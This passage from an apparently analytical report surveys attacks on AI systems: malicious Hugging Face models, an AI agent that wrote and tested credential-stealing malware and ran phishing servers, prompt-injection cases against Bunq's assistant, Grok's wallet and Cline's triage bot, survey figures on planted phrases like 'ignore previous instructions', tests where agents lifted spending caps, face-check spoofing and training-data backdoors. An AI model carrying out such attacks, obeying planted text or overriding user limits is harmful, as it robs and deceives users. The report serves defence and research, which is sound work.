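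Hugging Face removed the attackers' accounts after a complaint, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. The most popular fake contained no model and had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Hugging Face's automatic checks, which include scanners from Protect AI and JFrog, had raised no alerts. They looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, whereas the attackers used an ordinary Python script that did something harmful.

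Pluto estimates that the attackers' main wallet received about $5,000. That gives

$5,000 ÷ 32,000 downloads ≈ 16 cents a download.

In terms of the second section's test, V was tiny, but so was the cost of publishing another copy. The return might have been higher if the miners had run longer. Pluto saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining together and stop after about six minutes, perhaps because an administrator noticed. The remote access the attackers gained could also have been worth more than the mining, though nobody has reported that they sold it.

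Download counts were even less reliable in a case from May 2026. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI release that came with a password stealer. The copy reached the site's list of trending repositories with more than 200,000 downloads. According to Claw Times' *Fake OpenAI Hugging Face infostealer malware supply chain*, most of the 667 accounts that "liked" it seem to have been fake, and the attackers may have inflated the download count. A high count makes a repository look trustworthy, so attackers have a reason to inflate it.

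Other surveys of Hugging Face reach very different totals.

| Survey | What it examined | What it found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Düzgün | 3.27 million repositories, 226,310 with GGUF files | 5 malicious repositories | 1 in 45,000 of those with GGUF files |
| *Canary*, an anonymous audit | 185,000 GGUF models | 24 malicious templates | 1 in 7,700 |
| Protect AI, as reported by The Next Web (2026) | more than 4 million models | about 352,000 issues in 51,700 models | roughly 1 in 80 |

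Protect AI's total is more than 10,000 times Düzgün's. It includes anything "unsafe or suspicious", and a file from an honest publisher can be unsafe because its format allows an attack. *Canary* counts templates that secretly change a model's replies, which could include pranks and researchers' tests as well as attempts to install malware. Its claim of no false positives is hard to assess without knowing who checked the results. Düzgün's five are the clearest examples of criminal intent, but they come from one kind of scan on one day, so they are a minimum.

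The definition excludes some malware on Hugging Face. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that attackers advertised fake cheats for computer games on 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, which are small web pages and apps rather than model repositories, so a scan of models would not cover them. They resemble the fake image generator in the first section, because the attackers used Hugging Face only as a web host. If a report on "malware on Hugging Face" added these pages to the few dozen malicious models that researchers found that autumn, the total would rise about a hundredfold, even though the added pages are not attacks on AI.

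### The agent that stole its own keys

On 24 November 2026, two days before Düzgün's scan, a new account published a supposed version of Meta's Llama model. The files contained a credential stealer instead of weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises research by JFrog, explains that the stealer ran on the machine that had created it, 14 seconds after the upload. As designed, it copied the secrets it found there and posted them to Hugging Face, where JFrog could read them.

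The secrets included an API key, a database password and a list of tasks. JFrog concluded from these with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX had written, uploaded and tested the malware. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which it reached through an unofficial reseller. The agent was also operating a phishing server and a network of relays that sent traffic through home internet connections. JFrog couldn't identify the person in charge.

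The agent had given the stealer four ways to start: the model's own Python code, two pickle files, and a template that tried to break out of the software that processes it. Current versions of the standard software block the pickle files and the template unless the user turns off the protection. The Python code still runs if the user allows it.

After the accident, the account published nine defective test files, apparently to see how a particular program handled them. Five hours after the original upload, it released a new version under another name. This version had no weights or pickle files, so scanners for dangerous pickles had nothing to detect, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The new version searched for the settings of what seems to have been one specific system for running models. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign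 of a real victim.

This case connects AI-enabled crime with crime against AI systems more directly than the TeamPCP campaign does. An agent used resold access to one company's model to produce malware for the servers that run other models. The case also shows how AI can reduce c, the cost of trying, since the agent adapted its method within an afternoon. But the agent's first result was to expose its own operator. A careful human would probably have tested the malware on a machine that held no real keys, and a careful operator could have set up the agent to do the same. The mistake would be easy to fix, and one failed campaign can't show whether agents make these attacks more profitable.

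### Defences and their gaps

Safetensors, a newer file format, stores a model's weights without executable code. The software that reads it also rejects files with extra data at the end, so Mir2k could not have hidden its trojan there. But a Safetensors model still needs a chat template, which comes in a separate file, and its repository can contain Python programs. Pluto's miners and timdedid's templates would therefore have worked alongside Safetensors weights.

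Scanning works best against known attacks. Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files smaller than 2 gigabytes, according to KIberblick. A model with nine billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, so many ordinary models exceed the limit. Compression was a further obstacle in Mir2k's case. One of its files contained a compressed trojan, and the compression removed the patterns that antivirus programs look for. Düzgün's free tool checks for such hidden data and can rebuild the file without it, but criminals can also download the tool and test their next attempt against it.

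Pinning means specifying the exact version of a package or model to install, rather than accepting the latest. It protected users of LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made installation that included only pinned versions. Because a pinned version stays the same, it is safe only if it was safe to begin with. Anyone who had pinned Mir2k's earlier upload would have avoided the malicious template, but that upload already contained the trojan.

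Pinning a version label such as "v1" is less safe than pinning the code's cryptographic fingerprint. On GitHub, a label can be moved to different code, and TeamPCP moved nearly all of Trivy's. A project that pins a fingerprint receives either that exact code or nothing. Developers prefer labels because fingerprints are long and unreadable, and the Trivy attack depended on that preference.

A project that pins its dependencies and never updates them misses security fixes. Someone who had pinned an old version of Transformers in May 2026 would have kept the flaw that Pluto disclosed in June. A sensible compromise is to wait a few days before installing new releases, except for urgent fixes. The malicious LiteLLM versions were available for hours at most, so a one-day delay would have avoided them. Delaying works partly because other people install new releases immediately. FutureSearch discovered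 the malware by running it, and if everybody had waited, someone would have had to find it by inspection.

LiteLLM now builds its releases in isolated environments and signs its container images, which lets customers check that an image came from the company. A signature would expose an image that an intruder uploaded without the signing key. It would not help if the intruder controlled the signing system, so the scanner should not run there with access to the key. The same separation protects companies that install other people's packages, because a malicious package cannot steal cloud passwords from a build system that holds none while it tests new software.

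The easiest precautions with models are to refuse to run their Python code unless somebody has read it, and to replace the template in the file with one the user has already checked. ThreatRoundup also recommends letting servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it, which would have stopped ARTEX's stealer from sending anything out. These measures don't protect a home user who pastes a command from a chat window into Windows, as Mir2k's template encouraged. Programs that run models could warn users when a template adds its own instructions, but legitimate templates do that too, and people soon ignore a warning that appears every time.

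## Deceiving deployed assistants and identity checks

Mir2k's chat templates added instructions from inside the model's file. An attacker who can't change any file can often do much the same by putting text where a deployed model will read it. This leaves the model's weights, software and server unchanged. The same is true when a fraudster shows a false face to a bank's camera, or tries different payments until one gets past a fraud-detection model.

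### Why models follow text they should only read

An assistant that summarises a web page receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page as one long text. The developer can label the page as untrusted, but the label is just more text. Training makes the model respect such labels most of the time, but nothing guarantees that it will. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) traces prompt injection to this missing boundary between instructions and data. The paper studies indirect attacks, in which the attacker plants text in something the assistant reads for someone else, rather than messaging the assistant directly.

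Databases have a similar weakness, which caused the LiteLLM flaw described earlier. Programmers can fix it completely by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. But a language model receives both through one channel, and a useful assistant sometimes has to follow instructions in the text it reads. If a user says "follow the instructions in my accountant's email", the email is both data and a command.

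Developers can make indirect prompt injection harder by marking untrusted text, training models to rank the developer's instructions above all others, and showing them examples of attacks, but none of these measures fully prevents it. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

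An attacker may need very little access to deceive a deployed assistant. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test by their security company, Blue41, on a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent a customer €0.02 and wrote instructions in the payment's description field. When the customer asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the assistant fetched the description with them and could then deliver a phishing message inside the bank's own app, where a customer who ignores strange emails might well trust it.

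The harm depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. Bunq's assistant could give the customer false information. An assistant with permission to make payments could have transferred money out of the customer's account, and one that runs commands could have copied passwords.

### How a Morse code message emptied a wallet

On 4 May 2026 someone took 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB from a wallet attached to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) values them at $155,000 to $200,000. The wallet came from Bankr, a service whose bot carries out cryptocurrency transactions that people request in ordinary sentences. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet.

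Grok's wallet held a digital membership token that gave it wider powers to transfer money. According to CryptoSlate, the attacker noticed the token there before the theft. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) reports instead that the attacker sent the token to the wallet. If so, a stranger could widen the powers of somebody else's wallet by sending it a token.

The attacker then posted a message in Morse code on X. Grok translated it and publicly replied with the result, which asked Bankr's bot in plain English to send the DRB to a particular wallet. The bot treated Grok's reply as an order from the owner of the wallet that held the tokens and made the transfer. The recipient reportedly sold the tokens soon afterwards. The attacker's post has since disappeared, so CryptoSlate reconstructed this sequence from other posts and the public transaction record.

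Each program's action was ordinary on its own. Grok translated a puzzle, and Bankr's bot carried out a clearly worded request from an account with a wallet. The mistake was treating a chatbot's public reply as permission to spend. Bankr's developer, who goes by 0xDeployer, said that an earlier version of the bot ignored Grok's replies for this reason, but that a rewrite left out the block.

0xDeployer also said that 80% of the money had come back. The remaining fifth was worth between $31,000 and $40,000 at the reported values. Some reports called it an informal bug bounty, though a bounty is normally offered by the owner rather than kept by the finder out of the takings. Because most of the money was returned, the case is better evidence of how a theft can work than of how profitable such thefts are.

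CryptoSlate recommends controls that don't rely on the model, such as a list of approved recipients, a spending limit and human confirmation. The agent must not be able to change the spending limit. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten leading models bypassed the user's policies and lifted spending caps in a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale. A cap that the agent can lift protects no better than the billing caps that thieves with administrator access removed in the LLMjacking cases.

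### From an issue title to an unauthorised release

The theft of credentials from Cline, which makes a coding agent, involved no money but could have affected many more people. In December 2025 the company set up a Claude-based assistant to sort the issues, or problem reports, filed on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file one, and the assistant could run commands on its machine while handling it. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says this was "equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

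Cline let the assistant read the code and write to the issues, but not change the software. However, the assistant shared temporary storage with the automated job that built Cline's nightly releases. An intruder who controlled the assistant could leave altered files in that storage, wait for the nightly job to load them, and steal the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no response until he published it on 9 February. Cline removed the assistant within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong one for the npm package index. Eight days later, someone used the credential that still worked to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. It was available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on users' computers without their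 consent.

Cline's account explains how the injection could have worked but doesn't state outright that the intruder used it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to a specific issue whose title contained an injected instruction. According to the AI Incident Database, the intruder reportedly got the credentials this way. If so, the intruder must have planted the text before Cline removed the assistant. Either somebody then found the flaw independently, or somebody read Khan's article and acted within half an hour.

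The release did almost no harm, but only because the intruder added something harmless. A month later, TeamPCP had the same kind of access to LiteLLM's package and used it to distribute a credential stealer. The Russian-speaking gang in Anthropic's report also got keys by planting instructions in an AI vendor's testing system, so criminals seeking money already use this method.

### What researchers found on real web pages

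To estimate how common planted instructions are beyond these individual cases, Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as variations on "ignore previous instructions". After they excluded tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, 12,075 injections remained on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. More examples from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

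| Apparent purpose | Injections | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI's work, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Revealing whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extracting secrets | 13 | 10 |

An injection can have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total. Very few of these injections are crimes. In the broad sample, website owners had planted four-fifths of them, and the most common target was software that collects web pages in bulk. Someone who hides "return random numbers" in a page to annoy such software is discouraging unwanted collection rather than stealing. Only 13 of more than 15,000 injections tried to extract secrets, though another 157 contained destructive commands, such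 as deleting a database.

The true number is probably higher. The search would have missed instructions with unfamiliar wording and those in most other languages, and a malicious site can hide its instructions from visitors that don't look like AI agents.

Google searched the same public archive and found a similar mixture of pranks, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep AI agents away. It also found a few injections aimed at stealing data and several aimed at deleting files, mostly amateurish. Malicious examples increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, the number would roughly triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3). But Google doesn't publish the number of pages, so the increase could be from a small base, such as from 25 pages to 33.

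A third survey, by Palo Alto Networks, used the company's own security data, so its results unsurprisingly look more criminal. Irrelevant output was still the most common aim, at 28.6%, but 14.2% of the injections were meant to destroy data and 6.2% to make unauthorised payments. Instructions on one pair of sites directed visiting agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and those on another site directed them to buy running shoes.

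Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that look more like ordinary fraud. One asked agents for payments. According to SC Media, Zscaler linked the person behind it to ten code repositories for similar sites, which tried to get small sums from agents for settling copyright disputes or downloading market reports. Small sums make sense because an agent's owner is more likely to have authorised such a payment in advance and less likely to notice it. The other campaign imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency platform, and hid text telling AI models that the site was legitimate.

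It is less clear whether organised groups are behind many of the injections. In Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at the security company Forcepoint argue that identical templates on several sites suggest organised tooling. But Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections, and that one of them appeared on 1,018 websites, almost always once per site. Shared software or a setting that people copied from one another would explain this pattern better than an organised group would.

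### How often planted text works

None of these surveys could count successes on real websites, because a web page doesn't show what its visitors did after reading it. Khodayari and colleagues therefore tested 100 different injections from their collection by giving the pages to 13 models in four formats and asking for a summary each time. The model followed the planted instruction in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%.

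Models followed 3.9% of the injections when they received only the plain text of a page, compared with 1.1% when they received its HTML code. Plain text lacks the code that often shows a passage is invisible to human readers, which is a clue that something is wrong. Small models did worst, following 8% of the injections in plain text.

The lower figure for HTML overstates the models' resistance, since about a fifth of those trials ended in errors, mostly because the page was too long for the model. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

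A real crime could succeed more or less often than 1.6% of the time. Most of the injections asked for something silly, and a model that agrees to answer in German might still refuse to send $5,000. The models were also only writing summaries and had no money to send. On the other hand, the experiment used text that website owners happened to write, while a determined criminal could test an injection against a particular assistant until it worked.

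Even a tiny success rate may be enough. Suppose that one visiting agent in 10,000 both can and does send the $5,000. In the test from the second section, each visit is then worth

p·V = 1/10,000 × $5,000 = $0.50

and c, the cost of another visit, is almost zero. The same arithmetic makes email spam profitable. The uncertain part is how many visiting agents can pay at all, and that number grows as companies and consumers give agents access to money.

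### Add-ons that an agent trusts

Agents can also take instructions from add-ons such as skills. A skill usually contains written directions for a task, sometimes with a program attached, and users download skills from public marketplaces. The agent is supposed to follow the skills its user installs, so an attacker who publishes a malicious one doesn't have to make the model mistake data for instructions, which is the difficult part of an injection.

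A skill for organising invoices could include an instruction to send a copy of every invoice to an outside address. The instruction contains no harmful code for a virus scanner to find, and each step may be something the agent often does legitimately. A reader could spot the instruction, but few people read a skill before installing it. An update could also add the instruction after the first users had checked the skill.

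The research on vulnerable skills that Morris summarised doesn't measure this crime, because it covers skills with weaknesses that somebody could exploit, not skills designed to do harm. Treating vulnerable skills as malicious would class thousands of careless programmers as criminals. As with wallets, the practical defence is to limit what a skill can do. If an invoice skill can read invoices but can't send anything, the extra line has no effect.

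### Models that act as gatekeepers

Some injections target models used to keep criminals out. In December 2025, Palo Alto Networks found a page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to trick an AI reviewer into treating the advertisement as already approved. The attacker made some of the text invisible, encoded some of it and repeated the message in several languages. The company calls this the first known case of its kind but has not confirmed that any such attack has succeeded against a working ad-review system.

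Attempts to get past an AI reviewer made up 9.5% of the injections in the company's survey. (The chart's description gives 5.5%, but the shares add up to about 100% only with 9.5%.) In March 2026, Cloudflare (2026), which handles websites' traffic and runs their programs on its network, found a similar trick in some customers' scripts, which contained text meant to convince its AI-based detection system that the scripts were harmless.

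An AI system that screens submissions is a better target than an agent browsing the web in two ways. Someone who sets up a website to deceive agents has to wait for a suitable one to visit, but a fraudster who submits an advertisement knows that the reviewer will read it. The fraudster can also learn whether the deception worked by seeing whether the advertisement appears.

The same feedback helps people who probe fraud-detection models. These models typically score each payment on details like its amount, time and device, and the bank blocks payments that score above a threshold. A thief with stolen cards can't see the score but can see whether a payment goes through. If only the amount mattered, ten payments would be enough to find a limit between $0 and $1,024 to the nearest dollar, because each result can halve the remaining range and 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

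Real systems make this much harder. They combine many details, so a thief who finds the limit for one card learns little about another, and a few refused payments may lead the bank to cancel the card. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including repeated probing, and only a few cases reach the most sophisticated models. The system also delays its verdict, so a spammer can't easily tell which message triggered it. A bank can't delay a card payment for long, but it can hold a large transfer, which gives it time to check and leaves the thief with less information.

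### Fooling a face check

Many banks let people open an account by photographing an identity document and filming their own face. A matching model measures how closely the face resembles the photograph on the document and accepts it if the similarity is above a threshold. A separate liveness check tries to determine whether a living person is in front of the camera.

In a presentation attack, the fraudster shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photograph, a video on another screen or a mask. A liveness check can look for flat surfaces, reflections or the edge of the mask. In a video injection attack, which is unrelated to prompt injection, the fraudster makes the bank's app accept a false video in place of the camera's picture. This leaves none of those clues, because there is no screen or mask in front of the lens. The bank has to check whether the video came from a real camera on a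 genuine device.

A bank can defeat a pre-recorded video by asking the customer to turn their head or read out a number. This works less well against live face-swapping software, which puts someone else's face over the fraudster's as they move, so the fraudster can follow the bank's instructions while appearing to be that person.

A fraudster who uses an AI-generated face to fool the matching model commits both an AI-enabled crime and a crime against an AI system. A printed photograph can also fool the model without the fraudster using AI, while a cloned face on a video call with a bank clerk uses AI but deceives only a person. A statistic on "deepfake fraud" could include the video call and omit the photograph, so it would be a poor count of attacks on identity checks.

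The number of attempts matters as much as the quality of the fake. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a check wrongly accepts a certain kind of fake once in 200 attempts, and the bank allows three attempts per application. The chance of getting through is

1 − (199/200)³ ≈ 1.5%

which sounds safe. But a gang that applies in 1,000 stolen names would open about 15 accounts. This assumes that each attempt is independent, which is generous to the gang when it repeats the same poor fake and too cautious when it learns from each failure. Either way, a limit per application does little against a gang with many identities. The bank also needs to notice that the applications come from the same few devices or show the same background.

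### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Academic research on fooling models has mostly studied a more mathematical kind of attack. Suppose a detector gives an input x a suspicion score f(x) and raises the alarm if the score reaches a threshold t. The attacker looks for a small change δ such that

f(x + δ) < t

while the altered input still does its job, as a phishing page must still collect passwords. The gradient of f shows how the score would respond to a slight change in each part of the input, and therefore which changes help most. The turtle that an image classifier took for a rifle came from this line of research.

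Calculating the gradient directly requires the model's weights. Without them, an attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time. For an input with 100 features, each step takes 101 queries (one for the original and one for each change), and the defender may notice any of them.

Apruzzese and colleagues argued in 2022 that real attackers use simple tactics rather than inputs optimised to fool a model. They found no real incident involving such inputs in the AI Incident Database. They then examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages in July 2022 alone. Most of the phishing pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers closely examined a small number of the others and found decades-old tricks.

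They also looked at a 2021 competition to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing. But the third-placed team was the first to submit, and the winners were the last. A criminal who pays for labour but not for queries might prefer the third-placed method, yet academic papers usually measure only queries. Of 88 papers on attacking machine learning at four leading security conferences, just three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

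The phishing study covered only pages that the detector found hard to classify, so it would have missed a well-optimised attack, which the detector would confidently accept. The researchers' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)."

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for systems that detect network intrusions. It adds that attackers have good reason to avoid the method, since outsiders can't see these models' gradients or freely query them. But it relies on the earlier work for the claim that nobody has used the method, so it isn't independent evidence of that.

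The cases of 2025 and 2026 mostly support Apruzzese and colleagues. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 85.2% of the injections used what the company calls social engineering, such as claiming to be an administrator or calling the request a test. The thief who emptied Grok's wallet used a nineteenth-century code. Google found no significant use of the advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted this research at scale.

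There are signs that the gap is narrowing, though not through gradient attacks. The advertisement for military glasses combined many methods of hiding and disguising text, some of them familiar from published research, and the attacker had labelled each one in the code. The attacker was still guessing, but the guesses were well informed. Copying a prompt from an article takes minutes, whereas a gradient attack requires a suitable model and some mathematical skill. Research on prompt injection may therefore reach criminals faster than research on image classifiers did.

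Face-swapping software is still a ready-made trick for the fraudster who uses it, even though its developers train it with gradients. The training makes the face look convincing in general instead of optimising it against one bank's detector, and the fraudster doesn't need to know how it works. AI agents could do the mathematics for criminals who can't, which would lower c for optimised attacks just as it has for malware. Google expects injection attempts to become more common and more sophisticated for a similar reason. But an agent that can run a few hundred experiments overnight also makes crude guessing easier, and criminals have little reason to use a better method as long as guessing works.

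## Tampering with training and stealing models

An attacker who alters a model's training could do the work once and benefit for as long as people use the model, whereas someone who deceives a deployed model usually has to do it again for every crime. The trained model is also valuable, and a rival can copy it by stealing the weights or by collecting enough of its answers.

### How a hidden trigger gets into a model

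A language model learns in two main stages. In pretraining, it adjusts its weights to better predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, the developer uses smaller sets of chosen examples to turn it into an assistant that answers questions and refuses dangerous requests. An attacker can poison the training data in either stage. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that attacks on post-training require access that ordinary web users don't have, whereas anyone can publish a web page that ends up in the pretraining data.

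An attacker who tampers with training often aims to plant a hidden trigger, also called a backdoor or trojan, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular phrase appears. The attacker chooses a phrase that almost never occurs in ordinary text and writes documents in which the unwanted behaviour follows it. If the developer collects these documents from the web, the model learns the connection as it learns any other pattern. Little in the clean data contradicts the connection, because the phrase hardly appears there. The developer's tests will probably miss the trigger, since nobody types the phrase.

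The attacker can publish the documents and hope they end up in training data, but there are more reliable methods. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the security researcher Will Pearce presented in 2023. Some large datasets are spread across many web domains, and if an owner lets a domain expire, an attacker can buy it and replace the files there. Attackers can also edit Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of its text, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training set.

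### An experiment with 250 documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean 260 million poisoned tokens, so large models seemed fairly safe. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

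Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to this text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

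To measure whether a model was producing gibberish, they used perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) )

where p is the probability the model gives to each token. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The models wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

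The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, that gives

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016% of the training data

compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. The number of poisoned documents decided the outcome, and the share hardly mattered. The old assumption had overestimated the work needed to poison the largest model by a factor of about 600.

The behaviour was harmless, however. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant behaviours such as writing insecure code. A 13-billion-parameter model is also small by current standards. In a second experiment, Souly's team taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, but the backdoor slowly weakened with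 further training on clean text.

Researchers got a more dangerous result in post-training, where they taught a model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. An attacker would need access to the post-training data, perhaps as an outside contractor who helps write it.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training, and the other evidence is mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers poisoned about 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) that taught a model to refuse harmful requests. The trigger worked more than 90% of the time, but a later round of clean training, in which the model learned which of two answers people prefer, disabled the backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues found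 in 2024 that backdoors could survive safety training, especially in large models, though they too planted theirs after pretraining. An attacker who publishes poisoned pages therefore can't know whether the backdoor will still work when the model reaches customers.

Anthropic argues that needing only 250 poisoned pages helps attackers less than it seems to, because the hard part is getting any page into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could just make it longer. That is a fair point, but one enormous page of gibberish would be easier to filter out than 250 short ones. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also cites two studies from 2026 with findings that favour the attacker. One found that poisoned pages can get through realistic systems for collecting web text. The other found that the trigger need not appear in the poisoned text,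 so a developer couldn't find the documents by searching for it.

### Hidden triggers outside the laboratory

IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, started the TrojAI programme to detect hidden triggers. In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues conclude that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". TrojAI's researchers also tried their detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. The malicious Hugging Face models of November 2026 appeared after the report, but their hidden instructions were in the chat templates rather than in anything the models had learned.

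The strength of this evidence depends on how well the detection methods work. One method, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast but loses accuracy on large models, where a backdoor changes too little to stand out. The other, trigger inversion, works backwards from the bad behaviour to find an input that causes it. It did best in TrojAI's competitions, but language models have far too many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the number of possible five-token triggers is

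200,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶

and although a good method doesn't try them all, it still has a vast space to search. A trigger can also be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, with no fixed wording to find. Reese and colleagues say that LLMs make the traditional detection methods obsolete.

The lack of known cases is therefore better evidence about image classifiers than about chatbots. Even a detected trigger might not prove that anyone attacked the model, because models also develop "natural trojans" when they learn false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these in much the same way as a planted backdoor.

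### Why a thief would rather steal a key

Poisoning is cheap, so on the test from the second section it might look attractive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the poisoned pages have a 30% chance of ending up in the training data, the backdoor has a 20% chance of surviving later training, and the attacker has a 50% chance of using it before the developer notices. Then

p = 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 3%

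which is not much worse than the one in 20 in the key thief's example. But a key thief can find out within a couple of minutes whether a key works, and then try another. The poisoner has to wait months for the developer to train and release the model, and may get only one or two results a year.

The value V is also doubtful. To use the backdoor, the attacker has to get the trigger into the model's input, and someone who can do that can often use an ordinary prompt injection instead. Poisoning helps only if the model would refuse the injected instruction. The gibberish in the 2025 experiment would earn an attacker nothing, except perhaps through extortion.

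Selling the backdoor is no easier, because nobody can test it until the model exists, whereas a buyer can test a stolen API key at once. After the model's release, a seller who demonstrates the backdoor risks revealing the trigger phrase, and a developer who learns the phrase can block it. Sellers of stolen keys can use brokers, subscription plans and free resale software, but a backdoor seller would need to find a specialised buyer with a plan for that particular model.

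Smaller models that a company often retrains on its own customers' data are better targets. Reese and colleagues give the example of a system that detects network intrusions. An attacker who poisons its training data could train it to ignore any traffic with a certain mark, then use the mark in every later break-in. A gang could try the same with a bank's fraud-detection model by making many small, honest-looking payments that share an unusual detail. The gang would profit without needing a buyer, and might have to wait only until the next retraining. But the attack would work only if the bank retrained the model on those payments without a person checking them, and if the gang made enough of them to affect the model.

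### Attackers who aren't selling anything

Reese and colleagues cite spammers' attempts to get past Gmail's spam filter by gradually changing what it learns to classify as spam. If a filter learns from users' reports, for instance, someone with many accounts can try to do this by marking spam as wanted mail.

The same people might want chatbots to recommend their products. They could do this without a trigger by publishing many pages that praise the product, which is close to ordinary search marketing and often not a crime. They also wouldn't need to wait for a model to be trained on those pages, because many assistants search the web before answering. Khodayari and colleagues found promotional instructions on web pages, which suggests that some website owners are already trying to influence assistants through search.

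An activist who objects to AI may simply want models to work badly, and gibberish would be ideal for that. Someone who isn't expecting payment is less bothered by delay and loses little if an attempt fails. The many disruptive instructions in the same survey show that plenty of people have a motive to spoil AI training, but not that they have poisoned a model. Most of these people were also protecting their own websites, which is different from altering other people's pages or buying expired domains.

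A saboteur working for a competitor or a government could also wait. But saboteurs can now cause lasting damage faster by targeting AI agents, many of which keep a memory of earlier work and consult it later. Reese and colleagues describe an attack called MINJA, in which an attacker plants false records in this memory just by talking to the agent. The records can mislead the agent in later tasks, even though its weights haven't changed.

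### An intern accused of sabotage

Insiders can tamper with training directly, without planting web pages for a developer to collect. In October 2024, TikTok's owner ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for allegedly "maliciously interfering" with the training of its AI models (Fortune, 2024). Posts about the incident had already spread widely on Chinese social media.

ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). According to TechNode (2024), the company also wanted a public apology. It claimed that Tian had tampered with a training project's code in June and July because he was unhappy about how resources were allocated. It dismissed him in August. The code belonged to a research project in the company's commercialisation technology team, and ByteDance said the interference had not affected its official projects or other operations.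 The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) notes that it is unusual for a Chinese company to sue an intern, especially for such a large sum.

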